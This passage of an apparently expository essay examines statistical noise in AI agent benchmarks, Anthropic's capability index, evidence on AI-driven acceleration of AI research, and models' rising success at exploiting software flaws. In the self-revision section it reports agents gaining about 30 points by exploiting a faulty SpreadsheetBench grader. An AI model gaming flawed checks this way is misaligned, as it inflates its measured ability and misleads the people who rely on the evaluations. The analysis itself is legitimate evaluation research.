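runs of the whole benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. This is the earlier sample-size formula with runs in place of questions. Bjarnason and colleagues worked it out for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they had observed:

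| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points (median) | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entry for a 2-point difference at the median is 2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ², or 15.7 × 2.25/4, which is 8.8 and rounds up to 9. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the unrounded result to 35.3, which rounds up to 36. The smallest entries are too low because the formula assumes σ is known, and a tester with one or two runs can barely estimate it.

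With the usual single run per agent, the smallest detectable difference between two agents is 5.9 points at the median σ. Detecting a 1-point difference would take 36,000 attempts for the two agents combined, or about 15 billion tokens at this study's average trajectory length.

### What the ten runs leave out

All ten runs used the same 500 tasks, so the standard deviations don't include noise from the choice of tasks. For an agent that solves 34.4% of 500 tasks, the usual formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points. DeepSWE-preview's run-to-run standard deviation on R2E-Gym was 1.5 points, and subtracting that variance from the total leaves 1.5 points for the choice of tasks. Rerunning the agents does not reduce this noise, though pairing their results by task removes some of it when two agents are compared. Nine runs of each agent can establish that one beats the other by 2 points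 on these 500 tasks, which is a narrower claim than that it is better at repairing software.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 tasks that they carry out by typing commands, with at least five attempts at each. A LessWrong post, *Terminal Bench Leaderboard Rankings Luck or Skill*, compared each agent on the leaderboard with the next one down. Once the calculation included both kinds of noise by treating the tasks as a sample, the gap was within the noise in 24 of 25 cases.

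The three models are also well behind the best current ones, but measurements on 2026 models suggest that newer models are no steadier, at least on tests where they still fail often. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, repeatedly tested agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two versions of GPT-5.6 on 53 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The median standard deviation from retesting the same agent was between 3.5 and 4.0 points for each model. This is much higher than 1.5 points mostly because the test used fewer tasks. With the same noise per task, a 500-task benchmark would have a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.3 points, similar to the older models'. Noise was lower where agents got close to a perfect score, but the test has little room left to show an improvement there.

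In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested one agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol ten times on 20 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Scores run from 0 to 100 and depend on how many levels the agent completes and how few moves it needs compared with people. The ten scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a standard deviation of 4.0. Lehmann and Vahdati chose this agent after seeing its results, so it may not be typical.

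### Hardware limits and other settings

Rerunning an agent on the same machine also can't reveal errors that the machine introduces. A coding agent installs software, compiles programs and runs tests, and it fails if it runs out of memory or time, whatever the model's abilities. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were 6 points higher with the most generous hardware settings than with the strictest (p < 0.01). Tripling the limits that each task specified made no clear difference (p = 0.40). Going from triple the limits to no limits added nearly 4 points.

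The choice of scaffold can matter far more. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on nano-agent and 34.9% on R2E-Gym. The two scaffolds differ in many ways, including the limit on tool calls per attempt, which was 500 for nano-agent and 100 for R2E-Gym. Since changing the scaffold can shift a model's score by 29 points, scores from two companies that each used their own scaffold are weak evidence of which model is better.

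Faulty tasks also affect scores. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (*Benchmarks as Software*). After they fixed these, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), the largest gains came on tasks where agents had failed because outside software had changed, the hardware limits didn't fit the task or the instructions were wrong.

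The 28 fixes left the agents' ranking almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.96), so they have little effect on comparisons between agents run on the same edition of the test. They do affect comparisons between one agent's score on the repaired test and another's on the original. The same problem arose when the testing software changed halfway through the ten-version series. To prevent it, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench now number their releases so that a change in the first digit, as in version 4.0, means everyone has to run their agents again, and a change in the second means regrading the old attempts is enough.

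A setting can affect the difference between two models' scores even when it is the same for both. Version 4.0 gives every task a limit of eight hours, which the best models rarely reach. But Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or hit its output limit in its leaderboard run, in which it used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A stricter time limit would presumably have lowered Sonnet's score more than Opus's and so changed the gap between them.

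### Agents that revise their own software

In all these cases the agent stays fixed while people try to measure it, but some agents revise their own prompts, notes or scaffold code while the underlying model stays the same. Usually a model proposes a change, the revised agent takes a test, and a program keeps the revision if the score goes up. Each revision is a small step like those between model versions, except that here the noisy score determines which version is kept.

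Zeng and colleagues split the variance of a score reported for such a method into two parts:

variance of a reported score = σ² + τ²

Here σ² is evaluation noise, the run-to-run variance of a finished agent, and τ² is the variation in true score among evolved agents. Repeating the whole revision process from the same starting point produces a different agent with a different true score. Retesting a finished agent averages out only σ², so a researcher has to repeat the entire process to average out τ².

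They measured both in 1,030 complete runs, covering seven revision methods, six models and four benchmarks. σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points and τ from 0 to 12.3. They also reviewed nine papers that introduced or inspired these methods. In 171 comparisons, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results had an error bar. Detecting a true lead of 3.4 points on Terminal-Bench takes about 23 complete runs per method if each finished agent is tested once. Testing each agent many times reduces that to about 3, because most of the noise on Terminal-Bench is evaluation noise. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents, the number falls only from 10 to 5, because τ makes up more of the total noise.

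The Resolution Hypothesis, which the paper's title refers to, is that self-revision often stalls because the tests are too noisy to identify the useful changes that models propose.

To check that useful changes exist, the researchers had a model write 100 "skills" (pages of advice for the agent) based on its attempts at ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then tried each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. Using the best skill for each task gave an estimated success rate of 61.8%, compared with 49.2% for an average skill. Most of this gap is luck, since the best of 100 noisy results will look good even if all the skills are equal. Simulations in which all the skills were equal gave 58.4%, leaving a real difference of about 3.4 points. That figure depends somewhat on the statistical model. Under one stricter setting, it falls to 2.2 points and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

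The paper also points to a single skill that averaged 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the mean. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone could produce a gap that large. Each skill had 160 attempts, so its standard error could be as high as 4 points. With an error that large, the highest score among 100 equally good skills would be expected to be about 10 points above the mean.

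In a separate test with 100 skills and 11 tasks, choosing between two skills on the basis of one attempt each picked the better one 49.7% of the time, about what chance would give. A result near 50% is expected when the skills have similar success rates. If one succeeds 52% of the time and the other 49%, and a coin toss settles ties, a single attempt by each will favor the better skill 51.5% of the time, which is 50% plus half the difference between their success rates. AI judges that read the whole trajectory did no better, picking the better skill 45% to 49% of the time.

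Real revision programs usually average over more tasks than this, so the coin-toss result may make them look worse than they are. But two of the programs overstated their own agents' improvement. Over 16 runs per method on Terminal-Bench's validation tasks, split between two models, they recorded final gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers retested every intermediate agent up to eight times per task, the changes were between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The recorded gains were mostly lucky scores that got through the filter, as exaggerated significant results do in small studies.

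A lucky score can also cause better revisions to be passed over later. If an ordinary revision happens to score 80%, the next revisions have to beat 80%, and better ones can fail to. When one of the programs averaged 16 attempts per validation task instead of using one, its agents' mean score on the final test rose from 61.4% to 64.4%. The paper gives no error bar for that difference.

Large gains were detectable despite the noise, but many of them came from flaws in the tests. The grader that came with one method for SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet-editing tasks, treated every cell containing a formula as empty, so agents that learned to write plain values instead gained around 30 points. Across the benchmarks with such flaws, fixing the grading cut the median gain from 17.6 points to 0.8. Some gains remained, including 5 to 8 points from better searching on HotpotQA, which asks questions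 that require several documents.

### When the revisions are large

Lehmann and Vahdati studied much larger revisions. Nine combinations of model and reasoning setting each built three scaffolds from scratch for playing ARC-AGI-3 games, which gave 27 independent lineages. Each model then revised each of its scaffolds twice, using records of how the scaffold had done on five games. The researchers tested every version on those five games and on 20 others not used in the revisions.

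After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.4 points on the five practice games and by 2.8 on the other 20, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +7.4. The interval is wide because the changes varied so much across the 27 lineages. Their standard deviation was 11.9 points, so the standard error of the mean was 11.9/√27, or 2.3. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of 6.4 points, or 6.7 after allowing for uncertainty in the standard deviation. Detecting an average gain of 3 points would have taken about 126 lineages and cost around $85,000. The study was therefore too small to distinguish an average gain of zero from a useful one.

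More testing of the same scaffolds probably wouldn't have helped much. If they all had the 4-point noise of the one the researchers ran ten times, retesting them without limit would lower the minimum detectable effect only to 5.9 points. The rest of the variation is real, and some individual changes were large. In three fresh comparisons each, one lineage improved by an average of 31 points and another got worse by 17, and both intervals excluded zero.

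Many of the changes were so large that even a crude test could help to choose among them. The models were free to keep an old scaffold but never did. Picking whichever of the three versions scored best on the practice games would have raised the average gain on the other games from 2.8 points to 4.5, and cut the number of lineages that got worse from 12 to 5. Lehmann and Vahdati came up with this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new trial, but it fits with what Zeng and colleagues found. Five games can help to tell a 30-point gain from a 17-point loss, but would be nearly useless for skills that differ by 3 points.

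### Why small gains may not add up

Suppose that half of all proposed revisions make an agent 1 point better and half make it 1 point worse. A program tests the old and new versions once on each of 18 tasks, the number used for validation on Terminal-Bench by Zeng and colleagues, and keeps the version with the higher score. Zeng and colleagues measured a variance of about 0.073 per attempt for the unrevised DeepSeek agent, so the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(2 × 0.073/18), or 9 points. The program would keep 54% of the good revisions and 46% of the bad ones. After ten rounds the expected gain would be 0.4 points, compared with 5 for a program that always identified the better version. Making 16 attempts at each task would lower the standard error to 2.25 points and raise the expected gain to 1.7.

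In the invented series of ten model versions, the gains didn't depend on the tests. Each version built on earlier improvements even when a comparison had missed them. Real releases can work the same way if the changes behind them are good on average. If three quarters of the revisions in the example were good instead of half, a program that kept every revision without testing would gain 5 points in ten rounds. Noise prevents gains from accumulating when progress depends on telling good changes from bad ones and the differences are too small for the test to detect. A company that picked its training methods by single benchmark scores could have the same problem, though Zeng and colleagues studied only agents whose underlying model stays fixed.

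They also mention a kind of self-revision in which gains have accumulated steadily. Here the model rewrites a program that does a task directly, such as code for a graphics chip. The program's score is deterministic and retesting it takes few resources, so small improvements are much easier to identify. That fits the hypothesis, although they ran no experiments on it.

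## Claude models on Anthropic's capability index

Tracking a company's models over several years requires a scale that outlasts any single benchmark. The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Anthropic has its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which adds results from internal benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the AECI in April 2026 to check whether the company's models were improving faster than before.

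Errors in the scores matter more when measuring a change in the rate of improvement than when ranking two models, because a rate is the difference between two scores divided by the time between them, and a change in the rate is the difference between two such rates.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

The AECI uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, in the same units. In the form that Ho and colleagues used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that Anthropic's method follows, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

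score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where

- C_m is the model's capability;
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%;
- α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be placed on the scale without sharing any benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. In April, Anthropic's fit covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with Epoch's.

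Capability C and difficulty D affect the prediction only through the gap between them, so adding 10 to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged. Anthropic fixes the scale's position by setting Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130. The size of a point is also a convention, since doubling every C and D and halving every α gives the same predictions. A score of 160 therefore doesn't mean 23% more capability than a score of 130.

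The equation also shows why the best models have the widest intervals. Take three invented benchmarks with 400 independent questions each and an α of 0.2, and two models that are 1.25 points apart on the index:

| Difficulty of the benchmark | Score of a model at 160 | Score of a model at 161.25 | Gap (points) | Standard error of one score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
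| 150 | 88.1% | 90.5% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 160 | 50.0% | 56.2% | 6.2 | 2.5 |

The gap is 2.5 times the standard error of a score on the hardest benchmark and 0.6 times on the easiest. The easiest benchmark would be even less useful in practice, because one or two faulty questions per hundred would outweigh a gap of 0.4 points. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were easier than Mythos Preview's level, and calls the supply of harder ones a bottleneck.

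### The scores in September 2026

Anthropic names its models by class. Opus is a long-running class of large models and Mythos is a more recent one, with Mythos Preview as its first member. (Claude Fable models are Mythos models with stricter safeguards.) The system card for Mythos 5.1 gives these scores, all from a single fit:

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024) | 130 | none, by definition | |
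| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |

Here n is apparently the number of benchmarks with a score for that model. Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 2.3, 2.5 and 2.8 points. If the errors were independent, z would be 0.4 for Opus 5 against Mythos 5, 0.3 for Mythos 5.1 against Opus 5, and only 0.7 for Mythos 5.1 against Mythos 5. In July, when an earlier fit put Opus 5 ahead of Mythos 5 by 0.8 points, Anthropic called the two "statistically indistinguishable".

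The rise since 2024, however, is much larger than its uncertainty. Mythos 5.1 scores 32 points above Sonnet 3.5. Sonnet 3.5 is the anchor, fixed at 130 in every refit, so the interval for Mythos 5.1's score also gives the uncertainty in the gap. The lower end of that interval is 28 points above Sonnet 3.5.

Other measurements put the three recent models in a different order. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scores 159 on Epoch's public index and Fable 5 scores 161. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on CoBench, an internal test in which a model diagnoses real problems that Anthropic's engineers solved. Anthropic suspects this result is an artifact, because its staff find Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for such work.

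A single number also can't show how models' strengths differ. For example, Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 5 at turning software flaws into working exploits, though the two have nearly the same score on the index.

The public index also shows small differences between models released around the same time and larger ones between generations. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives that model a score of 152 and lists three rivals from the autumn of 2025 at 148, 151 and 153. Opus 4.5 ranked second when it came out in November 2025. It now ranks 61st, and the best score is 173.

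### What refits on 80% of the benchmarks measure

Anthropic calculates its intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The intervals show how much a score depends on which benchmarks are included. But if the benchmarks are a random sample of all the tests Anthropic could have used, the intervals are only about half as wide as they should be.

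A simple average shows why. Suppose results vary between benchmarks with standard deviation S. The average over n benchmarks then has a true variance of S²/n. Averages over a random share f of the same benchmarks vary around the full average with variance

(S²/n) × (1 − f)/f

With f = 0.8 the extra factor is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the spread between refits is half the true standard error. The spread is too small because any two refits share at least 60% of the full set of benchmarks. Refits on half of the benchmarks would have given about the right spread. A capability score isn't a simple average, but the same reasoning should hold approximately.

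A rough correction is to double the distance from each score to the ends of its interval, which gives about 153 to 171 for Mythos 5, 154 to 173 for Opus 5 and 154 to 176 for Mythos 5.1. The three models are then even harder to tell apart, but Mythos 5.1 is still at least 24 points above Sonnet 3.5.

Related benchmarks would make the true error even larger, for the same reason that MGSM's ten translations of each problem did. If several internal benchmarks test nearly the same skill, Anthropic would have to drop them together in a refit to see how much the score depends on them. The ends of the intervals are also noisy, because with 100 refits each end depends on the two or three most extreme results. This adds an error of around 0.7 points.

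The choice of benchmarks matters because Anthropic uses the index to draw conclusions about AI progress in general. In April, Anthropic named that choice as its greatest uncertainty. Someone who cares only about performance on Anthropic's own collection could fairly object that there is no wider pool of benchmarks to sample from. They would need a different interval, calculated by resampling the questions and rerunning the models.

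Adding benchmarks hasn't narrowed the interval so far. Between the fit in Mythos 5's own system card and the one in September, the number of benchmarks for the model rose from 67 to 97, but its interval grew from 8.1 points to 9.2. If all the benchmarks had been equally informative and independent, the interval would have shrunk to 6.7 points. Perhaps it grew because most of the added benchmarks were too easy for the model or gave results inconsistent with the earlier ones.

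#### Errors that models share

The calculations above treated the models' errors as independent, but they probably aren't. For instance, if Anthropic's hard benchmarks happen to suit Claude models, all of its recent models will score too high, and the error will mostly cancel in comparisons between them.

The July and September fits give some evidence of this. Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 to 159.46 and Opus 5 from 162.1 to 160.73. Both dropped by more than a point, while the gap between them changed by only about half a point. But this is just one pair of models, and the scores moved because Anthropic had added models and results, so this doesn't prove that the errors behave the same way.

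A paired calculation is better. It subtracts one model's score from the other's within each refit and takes the middle 95% of the 100 differences. The published intervals aren't enough to calculate this because each covers a single model.

Old scores change at every refit, so the measured gain between two models depends on which fit each score comes from. In the September fit, Mythos 5.1 scores 2.5 points above Mythos 5. Using the score from Mythos 5's own system card, 161.29, reduces the gain to 0.7. The shifts between fits are well within Anthropic's error bars, as Anthropic notes, but so are the differences between neighbouring models.

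### How long before progress is detectable

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published in April 2026, Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Suppose progress continues steadily at that rate, and every model's score has a normally distributed error with a standard error σ of 2.5 points, about the average for the three recent models. If r is the correlation between the errors of two models, the time between them that gives a comparison 80% power is

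months = 12 × 2.8 × σ√(2(1 − r)) / 13.6

| Correlation between the two errors | Published intervals (σ = 2.5) | Intervals twice as wide (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 4 months | 8 months |

Doubling the intervals and assuming that the models share much of their error, as the July and September fits suggest, gives roughly 8 to 12 months. A faster trend would shorten this. (The Mythos Preview card put the earlier slope at 15.5 to 15.7 points a year, which would take about an eighth off every figure in the table.)

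New models arrive much faster than that. Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5 since the September fit, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) is dated November 9, about two months after Mythos 5.1. At 13.6 points a year, two months of progress is 2.3 points, and the power to detect a difference of that size is about 10%. A small gap on the index between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 would therefore be very weak evidence about whether progress had slowed.

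### The jump at Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend. To measure the change in pace, Anthropic took the best-scoring configuration of each of its models and kept only the models that had set a new record. Using each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn as a breakpoint, it fitted one straight line to the models before the breakpoint and another to the models after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one.

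The ratio of the slope after the break to the slope before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

The data don't support a more than fourfold acceleration, because Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, and dividing by such a short time greatly magnifies the errors in their scores. If each score has a standard error of 1.7 points, as Mythos Preview's interval in a later fit implies, the slope between the two models has a standard error of about 14 points a year, nearly as large as the earlier slope itself. This again assumes that the errors are independent and that the published intervals are accurate.

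A range this wide is also what a single jump would produce. Suppose the underlying slope s never changes, but the last model is J points above the line. Over a period of T years ending with that model, the average slope is s + J/T, so

slope ratio = 1 + J/(sT)

Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the old trend line, which rose 13.6 points a year. That gap gives a ratio of 3.6 when measured from Opus 4.6, two months earlier, and 2.2 when measured from Opus 4.5. Over a full year, it would give 1.4. Anthropic's ratios differ because it fitted lines through all the record-setting models and used a slightly different earlier slope. The test can show that Mythos Preview was above the trend, but not whether later models would move further above it.

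Keeping only record-setting models makes the test more sensitive to luck. Of two equally good models, the one with the luckier score is more likely to count as a record, much as lucky revisions got through the filter in self-revising agents. Keeping only records also leaves out informative models. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within its error, but it had no effect on the ratio because it wasn't a record.

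Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see how much the ratio changed. It also refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to check whether the newest model always looks like a break when it comes out. That might happen, perhaps because developers have built few tests that the newest model fails. Anthropic described the ratio as relatively stable when benchmarks were removed, but wrote that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the change much better than its size.

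The choice of benchmarks could explain part of the jump. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AECI may contain many agentic coding tasks, since its scores correlate well with another measure that contains many. If Mythos Preview improved most at such tasks, an index with fewer of them would show a smaller jump.

### A step or a steeper line

Later models can help distinguish the two explanations. If there was a one-time jump, new models should stay about 6 points above the old line. If the slope doubled, that gap should grow by 13.6 points every year.

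In Mythos 5's system card, Anthropic reported a score of 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was above the old trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been, and Anthropic called this "inconsistent" with gains that compound from one model to the next. That claim was too strong, because Mythos 5 came so soon after Mythos Preview that a doubled slope would have raised its score by only two or three points, which is about the standard error of the difference between the two scores.

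By September, Mythos 5 had scored 2.4 points above Mythos Preview in one fit, and Mythos 5.1 had scored 2.5 points above Mythos 5 in another, for a total gain of 4.9 points in about five months. Over that period, the old slope predicts a gain of 5.7 points and a doubled slope predicts 11.3. Using the published intervals, this result is about seven times as probable under the old slope as under the doubled one, if Mythos 5's error cancels out of the sum as the errors of the middle versions did in the ten-version series. If the true standard errors are twice as large as published, it is only 1.6 times as probable.

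Anthropic now thinks the evidence suggests a "one-time event" that moved the whole trend line up, with progress continuing at the old rate. The Mythos models' results favor that explanation, but only slightly once the intervals are widened.

Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were both on the old line, but Opus 5, in July, was well above it. Adding up the gaps in Anthropic's various fits puts Opus 5 nearly 8 points above Opus 4.7, whereas three months at the old rate would have added 3 or 4. The same one-time improvement could have reached a second class of models a few months late, or the slope could have increased. Anthropic preferred the first explanation at the time but acknowledged that the picture was "not conclusive".

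### The threshold of doubled progress

The difference between a step and a steeper line matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. One threshold in the policy concerns AI systems that speed up AI research, which could start a feedback loop. A model can reach this threshold if automated research dramatically increases the pace of AI progress, for example by doubling it. The baseline is the fastest rate seen over at least three model generations.

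Anthropic reasons that if the AECI shows no acceleration in overall progress, then AI hasn't accelerated it. This reasoning has two problems.

Statistical power limits how soon the index could reveal a doubling in the rate of progress. If the slope doubled, scores would rise above the old trend line by 13.6 points a year, the same rate at which they ordinarily increase. Taking the published intervals at face value, and assuming the old trend's forecast is about as uncertain as a single score, a test on one new model would have 80% power to detect the doubling after about nine months. Several new models would increase the power, as would errors shared across scores. Anthropic argued that the earlier trend had been steady enough for a meaningful departure to be detectable. But seeing no visible departure from the old trend in the first few months is weak evidence against a doubling, and Anthropic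 concedes that its internal indicators also lag.

The other difficulty is that AI assistance could be preventing a slowdown. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a constant slope might already depend on a lot of help from AI. Anthropic wrote in September that internal use of recent models had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". A constant slope is therefore not evidence that AI is contributing little. Nor does a large contribution from AI mean that the threshold has been reached, since the policy's threshold is about actual acceleration.

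The index can't explain why progress accelerates. Anthropic attributed the Mythos Preview jump to human research, based on interviews with the people involved, and said that most of the details were too sensitive to publish. It also argued that individual productivity is a poor guide to overall progress, because research needs computing power as well as labor. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, and that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. More simply, Mythos Preview can't have caused the jump, because the jump happened before the model existed.

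#### METR's estimate

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, has since come to a different view of the trend. It wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after eleven weeks of work with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

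The jump that Anthropic describes explains part of this. METR's recent period includes Mythos Preview, and by the formula above, a one-time jump of 5.8 points in a year of otherwise normal progress gives a ratio of 1.4. If the earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 would require about 6 more points in that year. The difference could come from models newer than those in Anthropic's published fits, since METR also had data on unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It could also come from a lower estimate of the earlier rate.

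The interval excludes 1.4, but it doesn't account for METR's choices about how to do the analysis. Across the reasonable alternatives METR tried, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

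METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the total pace is 1.9 times the old one, as estimated, AI alone would bring it to about 1.7 times, slightly below a doubling. If the total is 3 times, AI alone would bring it to 2.6 times. METR's uncertainty therefore extends well to both sides of the doubling threshold, and outsiders can't do much to narrow it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

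METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) treats it as obvious that a doubling had been happening. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Two days later, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold. METR's numbers give the objection some support, since they make a doubling quite possible. They don't settle it, because the ratio varies widely with the choice of analysis and the 80% is tentative.

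#### The break in 2024

The choice of baseline also affects what counts as a doubling, because progress had already sped up once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* used a different test from Anthropic's. It fitted several curves to past data, including a straight line and one that bends upward, and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. This helps avoid choosing a more complicated curve just because it fits noise. Three of the four measures, including the public ECI, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

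Epoch dates the change to 2024 and says that improvement at the frontier "nearly doubled". In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst objected to treating this as evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, because the change came at least 18 months before AI coding tools were much help to researchers. Popst suggested instead that companies were rapidly scaling up new methods from a very low starting point, which would give a temporary boost.

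The timing supports Popst's explanation of the 2024 change, but the acceleration since October 2025 could have a different cause. The timing also means that METR compared recent progress with an already fast baseline, which starts in March 2024 and mostly reflects the faster pace that Epoch found. If the two indices measure roughly the same thing, a further 1.9-fold increase would make Anthropic's recent progress more than three times as fast as the rate before 2024.

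Anthropic's rule could become more demanding in the same way. If the faster pace continues for three generations and the policy then adopts it as the baseline, the next doubling would be measured from that pace. METR estimates the faster pace at 1.9 times the rate of 2024 and 2025, so the threshold would rise to 3.8 times that rate.

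## Single releases with unmistakable gains

Anthropic's index can't separate most neighbouring models, but several 2026 releases were so much better than their predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws that even crude statistics detect the change.

### A small step and a large one on the same benchmark

*CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. A model reads a description of a flaw and the project's code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The best systems succeeded about 20% of the time when the benchmark came out. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, with one attempt per task.

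Without pairing, the standard error of the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is

√(0.67 × 0.33/1,507 + 0.83 × 0.17/1,507) = 0.0155

or about 1.6 points. The gap is 16 points, so z is about 10. For Sonnet 4.6 against Opus 4.6, the gap is 2 points, the standard error is 1.7 and z is 1.2. Pairing the results by task would raise that to about 1.6 if Wang's rule of thumb holds, which is still not significant.

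Even if related flaws reduced the benchmark to 188 independent tasks, one per project, the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 would still have a z-score of 3.6.

The next gain was small again. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. That is less than one standard error above Mythos Preview's score. Anthropic stopped reporting CyberGym in July because the best models were too close to the maximum score.

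### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

Triggering a flaw is much easier than exploiting it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models get with 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model can earn up to 16 flags across five tiers. The lowest tier requires only reaching the faulty code, and the highest includes a full exploit, which runs the attacker's own code. Programs award the flags, without a human or AI judge.

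Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test uses about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. The model must find a flaw without hints and then exploit it as far as it can. Grades run from 0.2 for a crash to 1.0 for taking control of what the program executes, which Anthropic counts as a complete exploit.

These are the results from Anthropic's July system card and Anthropic's September one:

| Model | ExploitBench: average flags out of 16 | ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | OSS-Fuzz: any success | OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits |
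|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 | 38.5% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.61 | 222 | 78.7% | 17 |

The 410 ExploitBench runs consist of ten per flaw. In five of those ten, the software prompts the model to continue if it stops early, and the flag averages come only from these runs.

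Opus 5 produced 99 full exploits and Opus 4.8 produced two. Runs on the same flaw aren't independent, because a model that can exploit a flaw once can often do it again. Treating them as independent would give a z of about 11, but counting flaws instead of runs is a safer test. Each model had ten runs per flaw, so Opus 5's exploits must cover at least ten flaws and Opus 4.8's can cover at most two. In the least favorable case, Opus 5 alone succeeded on ten flaws and Opus 4.8 alone on two others. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 3.9% of the time, so the difference is significant even in that case.

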